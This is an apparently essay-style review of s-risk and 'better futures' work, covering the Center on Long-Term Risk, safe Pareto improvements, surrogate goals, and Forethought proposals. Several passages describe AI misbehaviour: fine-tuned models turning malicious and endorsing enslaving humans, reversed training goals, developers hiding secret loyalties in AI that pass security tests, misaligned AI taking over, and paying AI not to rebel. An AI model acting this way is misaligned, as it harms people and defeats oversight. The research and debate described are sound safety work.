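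The other claim is that turning the worst futures into ordinary ones would prevent many times more suffering than turning ordinary futures into perfect ones.

### When do the worst futures matter most?

Imagine a hundred equally likely futures. Forty are mild, with 2 units of suffering each. Fifty-nine are ordinary, with 10 units each, so the median future has 10. The last is terrible, with 100,000. Removing all the suffering from every ordinary future would remove 590 units. Bringing the terrible future down to the median would remove 99,990, about 170 times as much. Working on the terrible future would be the better choice even if it were a hundred times harder to change.

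The table shows the average gain per future, and what happens if the terrible future is less bad or less likely.

| Suffering in the terrible future | Its probability | Gain from bringing it down to the median | Gain from perfecting the ordinary futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 1% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 6 |

The third premise is false in the second and third rows. If the terrible future has a probability of 1%, it must contain at least 60 times as much suffering as the median future for the premise to hold. If it contains 100,000 units of suffering, its probability must be at least about 1 in 17,000. These thresholds assume that both kinds of improvement are equally difficult.

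DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect something like the first row. Ordinary suffering may disappear without our help, because people are getting healthier, caring about more kinds of beings and developing substitutes for meat. The universe also seems to contain very little suffering compared with what it could if an advanced civilisation filled it with minds. The first reason also counts against this expectation, since growing kindness and wealth should make terrible futures rarer too. The second shows how bad the worst futures could be but not how likely they are. David Pearce's project of abolishing existing suffering has the advantage of addressing a problem we know is real.

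So the case depends on whether anything could plausibly produce the terrible future. Researchers commonly use a typology from the Center for Reducing Suffering, which divides s-risks into incidental, natural and agential risks. Agential risks are those in which someone causes suffering deliberately.

### Suffering as a side effect

An incidental s-risk is a side effect of powerful agents pursuing other goals. The main example is the neglect of digital workers, for which slavery and factory farming are precedents. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds if doing so advanced its goals even slightly.

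A little concern might be enough to prevent this, depending on how much output would be lost. Suppose the people in charge would give up 1% of their output to spare their workers pain. If painless workers are 0.1% less productive than others, nobody suffers, but if they are 5% less productive, trillions of workers might suffer even though nobody wanted them to. Nobody knows how much less productive painless workers would be, or whether software can suffer at all. If painless minds turn out to be easy to design, this s-risk is unlikely.

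Indifferent agents might also create happy workers by accident. The Center concedes this but suspects that more arrangements of matter contain something terrible than contain something we would value highly. That seems a weak reason for pessimism, because the agents would choose workers for their productivity rather than at random.

Scientific curiosity could also cause suffering. Our descendants might simulate the evolution of many kinds of life to learn what other civilisations are like before meeting them. A detailed enough simulation could contain animals that really feel hunger and fear. Removing their pain would take effort and might make the results less accurate. Researchers have already caused suffering through animal testing and experiments on people without their consent. But we don't know whether such simulations are possible, or whether anything in them would feel pain. Cruder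 models may also be enough to answer most of a civilisation's questions.

In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe digital slavery and simulated suffering. They acknowledge that these scenarios may seem like science fiction, but report that some researchers think they deserve consideration because the stakes are high and the outcome would be irreversible. That is a good reason to investigate the scenarios, but it doesn't make them more likely.

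Our descendants might also spread wildlife, either by making other planets habitable or by sending simple organisms to them. If nobody protected the animals that evolved there, each planet might repeat Earth's long history of predation and disease. There may be little economic reason to spread wildlife, since digital minds could probably do useful work more cheaply than living things. But some people value untouched nature for its own sake, and a digital substitute would not satisfy them.

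### Suffering that nobody causes

DiGiovanni classifies the suffering that may already exist on other planets as a natural s-risk, because it would occur without any agent's intervention. The Milky Way alone may have billions of planets that could support life.

Our descendants might reach those planets and still not help, for the same reasons that few people now try to help wild animals. They might not care, have other priorities, or fear making things worse. Better forecasting should reduce that fear. People may also care more about suffering once they can relieve it, in which case concern would grow with technology. There is no evidence of life beyond Earth, and if no other planet has life, this risk doesn't exist.

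A rescue mission could do more harm than good, so DiGiovanni thinks it is safer to make future people more willing to help if they are already settling space for other reasons.

### Rulers, punishments and malicious machines

In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering intentionally, as cruel dictators have done. Psychologists have found that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism (the "Dark Tetrad") tend to occur together. DiGiovanni infers that people who enjoy causing suffering may be unusually manipulative and eager for power. A sadistic ruler with a stable regime and very advanced technology could cause suffering indefinitely.

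The correlations describe personalities, however, and don't show how often sadists win power. Few people want suffering for its own sake, and a sadist would need lasting control of a civilisation to cause it on a cosmic scale. AI companies could make this less likely by protecting their systems from hackers and preventing any one insider from taking control of them. Stable democracies may also help. DiGiovanni suggests that it may be easier to stop malevolent people than to influence AI, because we understand people better.

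Many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them, so a ruler can be dangerous without being a sadist. Hostility towards outsiders can strengthen this desire for retribution, and a dictator can use brutal punishments to display his power. The desire has been common throughout history, so DiGiovanni expects it to last unless people argue against it. It is less clear how retribution would produce suffering on a cosmic scale, since the punishments would have to last extremely long or reach a great many people. One possible remedy is to spread the arguments that Derek Parfit and other philosophers have made against the idea that suffering is good when people deserve it.

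AI systems could become malicious through training. Competition during training might favour spite, or a model might imitate vengeful people in its training data. There is some experimental evidence of malice, though only on a small scale. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, researchers trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page reports that some models gave misaligned responses in as many as half of cases. In a related experiment, training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture made 15.9% of its answers misaligned.

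These models were often inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. A model that gives a malicious answer may have no lasting goal of hurting anyone, let alone the power to do so. But the experiments show that narrow training can change a model's character in ways its trainers didn't intend.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which trainers instruct the model to show the bad trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. Because the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour in the training data, training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. In a simple test, researchers trained a model on Spanish replies written in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model replied in English but still used capitals. Later work found that prompts resembling the instruction can still bring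 out the unwanted trait.

This research could be useful even if AI alignment fails, since a misaligned AI that ignores us may cause much less suffering than one that aims to hurt us.

### Near misses

A near miss is an attempt to give an AI good values that almost succeeds and so produces a worse outcome than an indifferent AI would. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to torture anybody as an end in itself, but one trained to reduce suffering has to represent suffering and act on it. If an error reverses the goal, the AI will create as much suffering as it can. A subtler error could make the AI misidentify happiness and fill the universe with minds that are not happy.

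OpenAI once made a harmless mistake of this kind. It meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug caused the model to produce as much of that text as possible. So a reversed goal is possible in practice, but developers might still notice one in a far more important system, and the system might not gain control of the world even if they didn't. A near miss also requires developers to get almost everything else right.

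One possible precaution is to design AI systems so that no simple error could turn their goals into the worst ones. An early system with a limited task, for example, might not need goals about human welfare. Better alignment could make near misses more or less likely, depending on how close to success developers would have come without it.

### When AI systems fight

Wars have caused enormous suffering even when nobody wanted suffering for its own sake. Conflict between AI systems with different goals could do the same. An AI could also make threats like the one Alice makes against the animals Bob cares about.

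Intelligent agents can stumble into conflict even though it harms them all and they have a strong incentive to avoid it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and they crash if neither does. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how this could happen to two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can see what the other has done until later, both may commit to 60% and discover too late that their demands are incompatible.

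Each AI may prefer to make an unconditional demand rather than promise to back down if the demands clash, because an AI known to back down gives the other a reason to demand more.

Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will be rivals of roughly equal power, or whether they will be able to make commitments that others can check. If one system controls everything on Earth, conflict there is no longer a danger, though that system might still meet civilisations from elsewhere.

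Researchers in cooperative AI study how AI systems can avoid such failures. Some look for bargaining methods that systems with different ideas of fairness could accept. Coordination between AI companies might also help, because systems trained separately may have incompatible standards for bargaining or be unable to verify one another's intentions.

### An agreement about how to disagree

Much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's theoretical work concerns safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on a fair division of what they are bargaining over, only on a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails.

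In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A plans to demand a 50% share. B plans to demand 80% and to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Before negotiating, both adopt a renegotiation program, which changes a system's plan only if the other system has such a program too. With both programs in place, the systems make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, they fight for control without using the device.

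Suppose each percentage point of the successor's values is worth 1 unit, the device takes 100 units from each of them, and a fight without the device is worth an average of 20 units to each. The case where B had planned to demand only 50% also helps show why the change is safe.

| B's original plan | Payoffs without renegotiation (A, B) | Payoffs with renegotiation (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 50% | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
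| Demand 80%, with the device | −100, −100 | 20, 20 |

Whichever plan B started with, neither of them loses and both may gain a great deal.

But the table assumes that B's demand stays the same, and B might demand more if conflict were less harmful, much as insurance can make people careless. Suppose B thinks that A might back down and accept 20%. If refusal leads to doomsday, demanding 80% is better for B than demanding 50% only if B is more than 83% sure that A will back down. If refusal leads to an ordinary fight, B needs to be only more than 50% sure.

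A could therefore agree to renegotiate only on the condition that B makes the same demand it would have made if A hadn't taken part. Even that might not be enough, since B could demand 60% whatever A does, but only because it expects A to take part. If B had known that A wouldn't, it would have demanded 50%. Researchers have not settled whether A should object to this.

The two could also disagree about which fallback to use, which would bring back the original problem in a milder form. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to join such an agreement and would end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. One condition is that each agent can verify how the others would have behaved in other circumstances, which real AI systems might not be able to do.

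A surrogate goal is another kind of safe Pareto improvement. Suppose an AI cares about people and expects others to threaten people to pressure it. It could build a successor that cares slightly more about something harmless, such as keeping a pile of stones intact. An enemy would then get better results by threatening the stones. The successor would give in as often as the original AI would have, so the enemy would lose no bargaining power. But if the enemy carried out the threat, it would scatter some stones and nobody would suffer.

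Single combat is a rough human precedent, since a duel between two champions could replace a battle. So is "counting coup", in which warriors of the North American Plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. But an army whose champion lost could still break its word, so AI systems with credible commitments might keep such agreements more reliably.

DiGiovanni expects AI systems to use such methods by default, which limits how much good the research can do. But developers might rule the methods out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. He thinks this would add very little risk, but developers may hesitate to tell an AI when it can change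 its own values.

### Work that doesn't depend on one scenario

Projects like these help only if their designers understand the danger correctly. Someone who thinks all the scenarios are too speculative might prefer work that would help in many of them. If the people and machines that hold most power in the long run care enough about preventing vast suffering, they will probably prevent it. One broad strategy is therefore to promote suffering-focused ethics, or just a norm against taking risks with mass suffering.

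Such advocacy can backfire by provoking opponents to promote the opposite values, and it may inspire people to take drastic steps based on a poor understanding of the consequences. DiGiovanni recommends arguments that open-minded people would welcome even if they disagreed with the conclusion. Extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, known as moral circle expansion, carries another risk, because people who value digital minds may also want to create more of them.

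Better political institutions could help without changing anyone's ethics. If groups are willing to compromise, a minority that cares about powerless minds may be able to protect many of them by giving up something else. Less polarisation and more international cooperation would make such compromises easier, and might also slow the races that tempt AI developers to neglect safety. A company racing to release a product has little reason to spend money preventing unlikely disasters if that work doesn't improve the product's ordinary performance.

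A third approach is to build capacity for later. Researchers can write guides to the warning signs of vast suffering and learn subjects that may be useful, such as history, game theory and machine learning. Later researchers will know more about the dangers but have less time to prepare. The usefulness of this approach depends on whether there are still researchers with some influence when the knowledge is needed.

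### Who does this work?

80,000 Hours, which advises on careers that do good, estimates in *‘S-risks’* that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk is the main organisation doing this work. According to its *Transparency* page, it started in 2013 with volunteers, spent $28,422 in 2014, and has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021. Its funders include Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

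The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025, and that one of his two successors left in August. That year, the Center settled on two research agendas, one on malicious personas in AI models and the other on safe Pareto improvements. It also began to study whether training an AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful, but had not published results by the end of the year. It sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, which would cover expenses including one to three more empirical researchers, a theorist and a community coordinator.

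In February 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. Participants said the ideas needed clarifying and recommended testing models for plainly bad behaviour. The research agenda that followed in April included tests of whether current models make rash commitments that would rule out such agreements. According to the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), "very limited capacity" is slowing this work. Of the eight 2026 summer fellows, six worked on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements. The Center also planned a four-week online course for August to train more people.

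The Center for Reducing Suffering is smaller and works more on ethics, politics and the general causes of s-risks. In an older appeal for donations, it put its yearly budget at around $125,000 and expected to need at least $200,000 the following year. Neither organisation has yet shown that it has made a terrible future measurably less likely. The experiments on personas have produced the most concrete results so far, and they concern a danger that many other AI researchers also want to prevent.

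That overlap makes the count of 50 people somewhat misleading. Anyone who reduces polarisation, secures an AI company's systems or prevents wars may also reduce s-risks without thinking about them. The donor should ask the institute what it would do that nobody else is likely to do. Work on safe Pareto improvements is a better answer than general work on political cooperation.

### Are the worst futures too unlikely?

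80,000 Hours "sometimes" recommends that people work on s-risks. It thinks this work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer good opportunities than in its top priorities. It thinks the future will very likely contain some suffering, possibly more than Earth has seen so far. But if s-risks are defined as outcomes worse than extinction, it guesses that they are much less likely than extinction, though it says the subject is so neglected that it's hard to know.

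The Center on Long-Term Risk answers that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. Ten independent scenarios with a 1% chance each have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one disaster. This argument is weaker if the scenarios depend on the same conditions. Suppose all ten require a civilisation that settles space and doesn't care about digital minds, and such a civilisation has a 2% chance of arising. If each scenario has a 50% chance of happening in that civilisation, each still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster is only about 2%. Many of the scenarios above share such conditions, so adding to the list may not raise the total risk much.

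Bias could push the estimates in either direction. The Center argues that people avoid thinking about horrific possibilities and believe what they would like to be true. But some of the first researchers chose the subject by asking what would be worst, and then looked for ways it might happen. People who search like that tend to find reasons for concern even if there is little cause for it.

A less likely outcome can still matter more if it is bad enough. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and would eliminate a future worth 0.1, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. The expected loss is 0.01. Suppose an s-risk has a 0.1% chance and would replace that same future with one worth −1. The expected loss is about 0.0011, only a ninth as much. If a donor gives suffering more weight and values the bad future at −10, the two expected losses are almost equal.

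The neglect of s-risks could then favour the institute. One more researcher adds 2% to a field of 50 people, but 0.04% to a field of 2,500. If each 1% increase in the workforce achieved the same share of either field's goal, the new researcher would do more good on s-risks, even in the case where the loss from extinction is nine times as large. But assuming equal returns is a large assumption, because nobody yet knows which interventions against s-risks work.

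Some philosophers also think it irrational to let a tiny probability of an enormous disaster outweigh a much more likely but smaller one. DiGiovanni acknowledges that nobody has shown s-risks to be highly probable, but thinks they may not be improbable enough for this objection to apply. 80,000 Hours' guess is too vague to show whether it does, since "much lower" than the risk of extinction could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. A donor who cares a great deal about suffering could reasonably put the institute first if the probability is one in a thousand, but at one in a million she would need either to weigh suffering extraordinarily heavily or to expect a future far worse than the one in this example.

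## What would make the futures in which we survive better?

Before giving the policy group a million dollars, the donor would want to know what it plans to do. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists many ideas, but warns that they are not deeply vetted and that many may turn out to be misguided or even harmful. Most of the ideas concern the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at everything, because MacAskill expects many lock-ins to follow it.

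### Postponing decisions and improving them

Forethought distinguishes between postponing irreversible decisions until people are wiser and improving the decisions themselves by changing the values, rules or people in place when lock-in happens.

A short postponement can have a lasting effect. A ten-year ban on claiming other planets could shape the next billion years if people use the time to find a better way to divide the planets. The policy group doesn't need to know the right answer, but later people have to be better placed to find it, and nobody must settle the matter by force in the meantime. Someone who tries to improve a decision doesn't have to hold anybody back, but she has to know which outcome is better, and her change has to survive until the lock-in preserves it.

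Suppose governments have to settle the rights of digital minds for good. A good settlement makes the future worth 1, and a bad one makes it worth 0.2. If they decide today, they have a 30% chance of getting it right, and the future is worth 0.44 on average. If they wait twenty years, the chance is 60% and the average is 0.68. A campaign that raised today's chance to 40% would gain 0.08, a third of what waiting gains. But suppose there is also a chance *p* that somebody seizes control during those twenty years and makes the future worthless:

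Value of waiting = 0.68 × (1 − p)

Waiting is then better than deciding today only if *p* is below about 35%.

The broadest way to postpone decisions is to slow down AI progress, especially during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Forethought is hopeful that America and China could both slow down, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten the leaders of both countries. Each government may fear that its rival will secretly keep going, but Forethought thinks each would probably catch the other cheating. America could limit how many power stations it builds each year and see whether China does the same. This would fail if better software alone could drive the explosion, since software research is much harder to see than a power station. On Forethought's *Our research* page, Avi Parrack argues that America's lead is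 probably large enough for it to slow down, since it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He worries most about problems that coincide, such as export controls failing during a slowdown.

### Preventing a seizure of power

A coup usually needs help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that protection. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought in 2025, describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Developers could hide a secret loyalty in a system that passes every security test. Or a few officials could have sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

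One proposed safeguard is for armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier's system has an independent 10% chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter. With three suppliers instead of one, the plotter's chance of success falls from 10% to 0.1% if he needs all three systems, but rises to about 27% if any one is enough. If all three systems are built on the same model, so that either all are corrupted or none are, his chance stays at 10%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if their systems are built independently and can block one another.

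Even without a coup, the organisation that builds superintelligence might end up governing the world. It has to decide whom the AI obeys, and its board will probably make the final decision wherever the rules are unclear. If the AI soon does more than 99% of the economy's work, that board could be more powerful than any government. Forethought therefore favours either a project shared by several countries or a single country that divides power widely at home. America's allies could also use their position in the chip industry to bargain for a share of control. These measures could backfire. A project strong enough to keep every rival out is also the most attractive target for anyone plotting a coup, and helping democracies stay ahead may speed up an arms race.

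MacAskill thinks the leading country has a selfish reason to share, since a guaranteed 80% of a vast pool of resources is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of it. That is true for people whose wants can eventually be satisfied. But the rulers we should worry about want as many galaxies as possible, so they would value the two options equally.

### Giving AI systems a good character

Developers can try to make an AI unable to do harm (control), willing to let people correct it (corrigibility), or motivated to do good (value-alignment). Forethought wants more work on value-alignment. This matters even if humans stay in charge, because they will rely heavily on AI advice and, like a president, will usually do better with decent advisers than with cronies.

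The first measure in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (March 2026) is an independent organisation that would test whether AI models are honest, refuse the right requests, and follow their developers' published rules. It would also suggest better rules. This would give companies a reason to fix a model's bad behaviour before it advised governments.

It is harder to say what a good character is. MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and to want whatever is really good, instead of a fixed list of things their developers think are good. An AI with slightly wrong values will try to keep them, but one with a slightly wrong way of reasoning about ethics might correct itself. But an AI that follows its own moral reasoning is less predictable and may be harder to control. Companies also want to avoid controversy, so MacAskill doubts they will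 build one. A compromise might be to let AI advisers reason freely about ethics but give them no power to act on their conclusions.

### If a misaligned AI takes control anyway

Value-alignment might help even if it partly fails. An AI that cared about us a little might take over without violence and leave us a flourishing society on Earth. Letting us keep all the sunlight that falls here would take only about a billionth of the sun's output. The value of the future would depend far more on what the AI did with everything else. It might fill space with paperclips, with simulations of its enemies being tortured, or with a strange but happy civilisation of its own.

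Suppose an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would make the future worthless, while other futures are worth 0.1. Making the takeover future worth 0.05 would add 0.005 to the expected value, as much as halving the chance of a takeover. Forethought points to research on which traits training can influence and which ones we would want a misaligned AI to have. But a training process that has failed to make an AI obedient may also fail to make it kind, and an AI with a slightly wrong idea of kindness could produce a worse future than an indifferent one would, as in a near miss.

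Another approach is to pay AI systems not to rebel. Elliott Thornley and MacAskill argue in another Forethought paper for training AI systems so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them. As an illustration, let an AI's satisfaction with *x* units be x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1. If a rebellion has a probability *p* of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing, its expected satisfaction from rebelling is about *p*. It will prefer a guaranteed payment if

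x > p / (1 − p)

If the AI has a 50% chance of success, anything over one unit is enough, however large the universe is. At 90% it takes more than nine units, and at 99.9% more than 999. Deals like this are therefore most useful while AI systems are too weak to be confident of winning. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an organisation to broker them. An AI would admit that it is misaligned and help with safety research in return for a reward, but it would have to believe that people will deliver the reward.

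### What rights should digital minds have?

The possibilities range from people owning digital minds, as they now own software, to digital minds owning themselves, earning wages and voting. If a million digital minds could vote and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber eight billion humans within 13 years.

The policy group could start small by getting governments and AI companies to say in their policies that the welfare of digital minds matters. Even vague statements may have lasting effects if they are made before anyone depends on owning digital minds. Once people do, they will resist giving up the profits. Digital minds may not object to being owned, since Forethought expects companies to train their AI systems not to ask for rights.

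Giving AI systems rights too early could make it easier for them to take control, or could protect machines that feel nothing. Countries that grant these rights might lose business to countries that don't. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* adds that the subject could become politically divisive, and that AI systems may more easily persuade people who see them as minds.

MacAskill suggests temporary laws for decisions we don't yet know how to make, such as which rights to give AI systems. There is a good reason to begin with welfare rights. A ban on causing AI systems apparent distress could lapse if it proved pointless, but a temporary right to vote would be almost impossible to withdraw, because the new voters could vote to keep it.

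### Who gets the resources in space?

MacAskill expects that without an agreement, the rule will be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab a star system keeps it. Control of space could also determine who has power on Earth. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches our planet, so whoever captured much of it could outgrow every rival without a war.

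An easy first step would be to add a clause to new space laws requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. It would disrupt hardly anyone's plans, so it might pass without much resistance. Governments could also agree on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a treaty signed now might be worse than one that superintelligent AI could help us write later.

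Reauthorisation clauses are meant to solve this problem by ending a law unless governments renew it. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and the new agreements took effect four years after that. Countries other than America were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

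If a ban on claiming stars expires, whoever seizes a star can once again keep it, so the country with the best rockets has a strong reason to block renewal. Such a ban should probably stay in force until governments agree on a replacement, while a grant of property in space should expire by default.

The danger may also be less urgent than it sounds. In another Forethought paper, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse estimate about a 5% chance that growth in space would give the first country there a decisive advantage over everyone else, and about an 85% chance that it would gain a large lead from which others could recover.

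Once settlers have left for other stars, nobody on Earth could punish them for breaking an agreement. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor develop a proposal to put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe, strong enough to overrule the settlers and programmed to enforce a few universal rules. It might prevent torture or a reckless scramble for resources. But it would also lock in those rules, and a mistake in its design would spread to every colony. These risks are an argument for delaying departure until people know which rules they want to enforce.

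### Better collective decisions

Improving how people make decisions could help with all these problems at once. The civilisation in the earlier example scores 70% on each of five factors, which gives a product of 0.17. Raising one factor by a tenth raises the product by a tenth, to about 0.18, while raising all five by a tenth raises it to 0.27.

One well-studied reform is approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 40% of voters want Ann, 35% want Bea and 25% want Cal, and everyone else likes Ann least. If each person has one vote and backs their favorite, Ann wins. Under approval voting, if Cal's supporters also vote for Bea, she wins with 60%. The evidence for such reforms is decades old, but Forethought knows of hardly any major institution that has adopted them, because changing the rules changes who wins. It may be easier to get good rules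 into institutions that don't exist yet, such as a body for governing space.

Besides helping people vote, AI could help them reason. An independent agency could rate models on whether they leave users better informed, much as credit agencies rate borrowers. Philanthropists could also pay for AI to do large amounts of research on ethics and strategy as soon as it is good enough. But AI may get better at persuasion before it gets better at moral reasoning, and people can't easily tell a wise adviser from a flatterer. MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, because governments adopt new technology slowly. That seems plausible for governments, but less so for individuals who already take personal problems to chatbots.

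### Which of these has anyone started?

Some of this work has begun. Anthropic, an AI company, has hired for a role concerned with AI welfare. According to *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, Forethought was working on AI character evaluation in March 2026 and running a six-month fellowship on space governance with three full-time scholars. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have collected ratings of philosophical arguments. These ratings could help train AI systems to reason better, though training would probably need dozens of times as many. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists four essays from January 2026 on how countries could build or govern advanced AI together.

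Most of this work is still research. The welfare role is closest to practice because it is inside a company that decides how to treat its AI systems. But hiring someone doesn't show that any system is better off. A donor would learn more from a change in a law, a contract or a company's training methods.

Some opportunities may also disappear. Forethought suggests an informal union of AI researchers who would refuse to work for companies that cross agreed limits. The researchers have influence now because companies can't easily replace them, and they will lose most of it when AI can do their jobs.

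### Does viatopia give any guidance?

The policy group can't do everything, so MacAskill proposes that it choose what to do by aiming for viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares this approach to that of a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but can see that a good education would help.

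Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, and later generations have usually found their ideals appalling. The opposite approach, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill doubts that this will work when superintelligence brings many enormous problems at once and solving some makes others harder. Viatopia is meant to guide people without committing them to one ideal society. One version is the long reflection, a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what a good future would be before trying to create it.

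Defining viatopia as being on track for a near-best future only restates the aim, so the definition by itself gives little guidance on how to get there. That guidance has to come from the list of what a society in viatopia would have. Forethought's provisional list includes wealth, technology, little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and to trade. These are supposed to be useful whatever a society is aiming for.

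But things that help with any aim also help with bad ones. A rich and peaceful civilisation that doesn't care about digital minds can create many more miserable digital workers than a poor one can. Whether the future is good then depends on the other items on the list, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging reflection, and letting better arguments win. Those items can conflict. MacAskill wants the institutions of viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but that would itself lock something in. The list also includes reasons both to speed up AI to cure diseases and to slow it down to gain wisdom.

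Even so, the idea rules out some choices for the policy group, such as supporting a ruler with excellent values who wants permanent power, or dividing the galaxies forever under today's ideas of fairness. It is most useful as a warning against irreversible choices and helps much less in choosing between two reversible ones.

### Widening the moral circle

Good institutions may not help beings whom nobody cares about. Advocates of moral circle expansion try to get people to care about them. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, say a community's moral circle has expanded when it gives more moral consideration to beings who used to get less than full consideration. Someone can agree that a circle has expanded in this sense and still think the expansion was a mistake.

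They want humanity to include all sentient beings, meaning all those who can have good or bad experiences. Their argument has two premises:

1. All sentient beings matter at least to some extent, because our choices can be good or bad for them.
2. People now ignore the interests of some sentient beings.

This is compatible with almost any moral theory, including those on which people matter more than insects, or forests matter too. But it doesn't show that widening the moral circle should be a priority. It should be one only if campaigns can widen the circle, and if the concern they create spreads to new kinds of minds and lasts until somebody has power over vast numbers of them.

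Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, when the trade was still highly profitable, so moral campaigning can defeat strong economic interests. William Wilberforce, who fought for abolition, also helped found one of the first animal protection societies. This shows that the two causes appealed to some of the same people, but it doesn't show that abolition made the public kinder to animals. The psychological evidence has a similar weakness. People who rank humans far above animals also tend to be more prejudiced against other races, but both attitudes may come from a general preference for hierarchy that no single campaign would change.

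Moral circles can also shrink. Some Roman philosophers extended natural rights to animals, but later ones did not. People also may not act on the views they express. About 87% of American adults agree that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet around 99% of those animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5% or 6% since 1999.

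*The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* tentatively recommends working on attitudes anyway. Future decision-makers will probably know more than we do and have more control over their surroundings, so their actions will depend more on what they care about. The American figures show that attitudes achieve little when acting on them is inconvenient, but attitudes would achieve more in a future where workers that feel no pain cost almost nothing extra.

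Anthis and Paez suggest starting with groups at the edge of the moral circle today, and think that farmed animals may be the "gateway" to concern for artificial minds. They also propose campaigning for the legal personhood of animals, partly because it could set a precedent for AI systems. A commenter on *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through artificial intelligence alignment* suggests, not entirely seriously, that if the values of AI developers matter most, a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind might do more good than abolishing factory farming. Campaigners do have to decide which people's moral circles they most need to expand.

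Paul Christiano argued in 2013 against trying to change society's values, partly because people will revise them on reflection anyway and partly because campaigns for opposing values cancel out. Anthis and Paez reply to the first point that moral circle expansion isn't inevitable and that values could be locked in before people reflect on them. The second point applies less to moral circle expansion than to most causes, since few people want chickens or digital workers to suffer, though those who profit from them may still fight back.

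### Could wider concern do harm?

A community might include beings that don't matter morally, which would leave fewer resources for those that do. Anthis and Paez reply that in the past people have far more often excluded beings who mattered than included things that didn't. This is a good reply about animals but a weaker one about AI, because companies can design a product to seem sentient, and wrongly including it could give it political power as well as resources.

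A more familiar worry is that people who value digital minds may want to create more of them. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, observes that we already expand the moral circle in practice by creating new beings who might matter. Suppose a society that cares nothing for digital minds creates a billion of them as workers, and 20% are miserable. A kinder society creates 100 billion for their own sake and looks after them, and only 1% are miserable. The kinder society has a billion miserable minds, compared with 200 million in the first, along with 99 billion happy ones.

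A symmetric utilitarian would probably welcome an expanded moral circle, but someone with a suffering-focused view might not. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding imagines people who would accept one day of the worst suffering for ten years of sublime happiness. If 10³⁰ beings each lived for a century on those terms, they would endure more than 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* suggests that people who think it wrong to create new lives may therefore want to narrow the circle.

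Narrowing the moral circle would be a mistake if indifferent people create most digital minds for their usefulness, because it would remove those minds' protection without reducing their numbers much. Vinding still expects moral circle expansion to do good on balance, but trusts it less than promoting concern about suffering, and recommends doing both.

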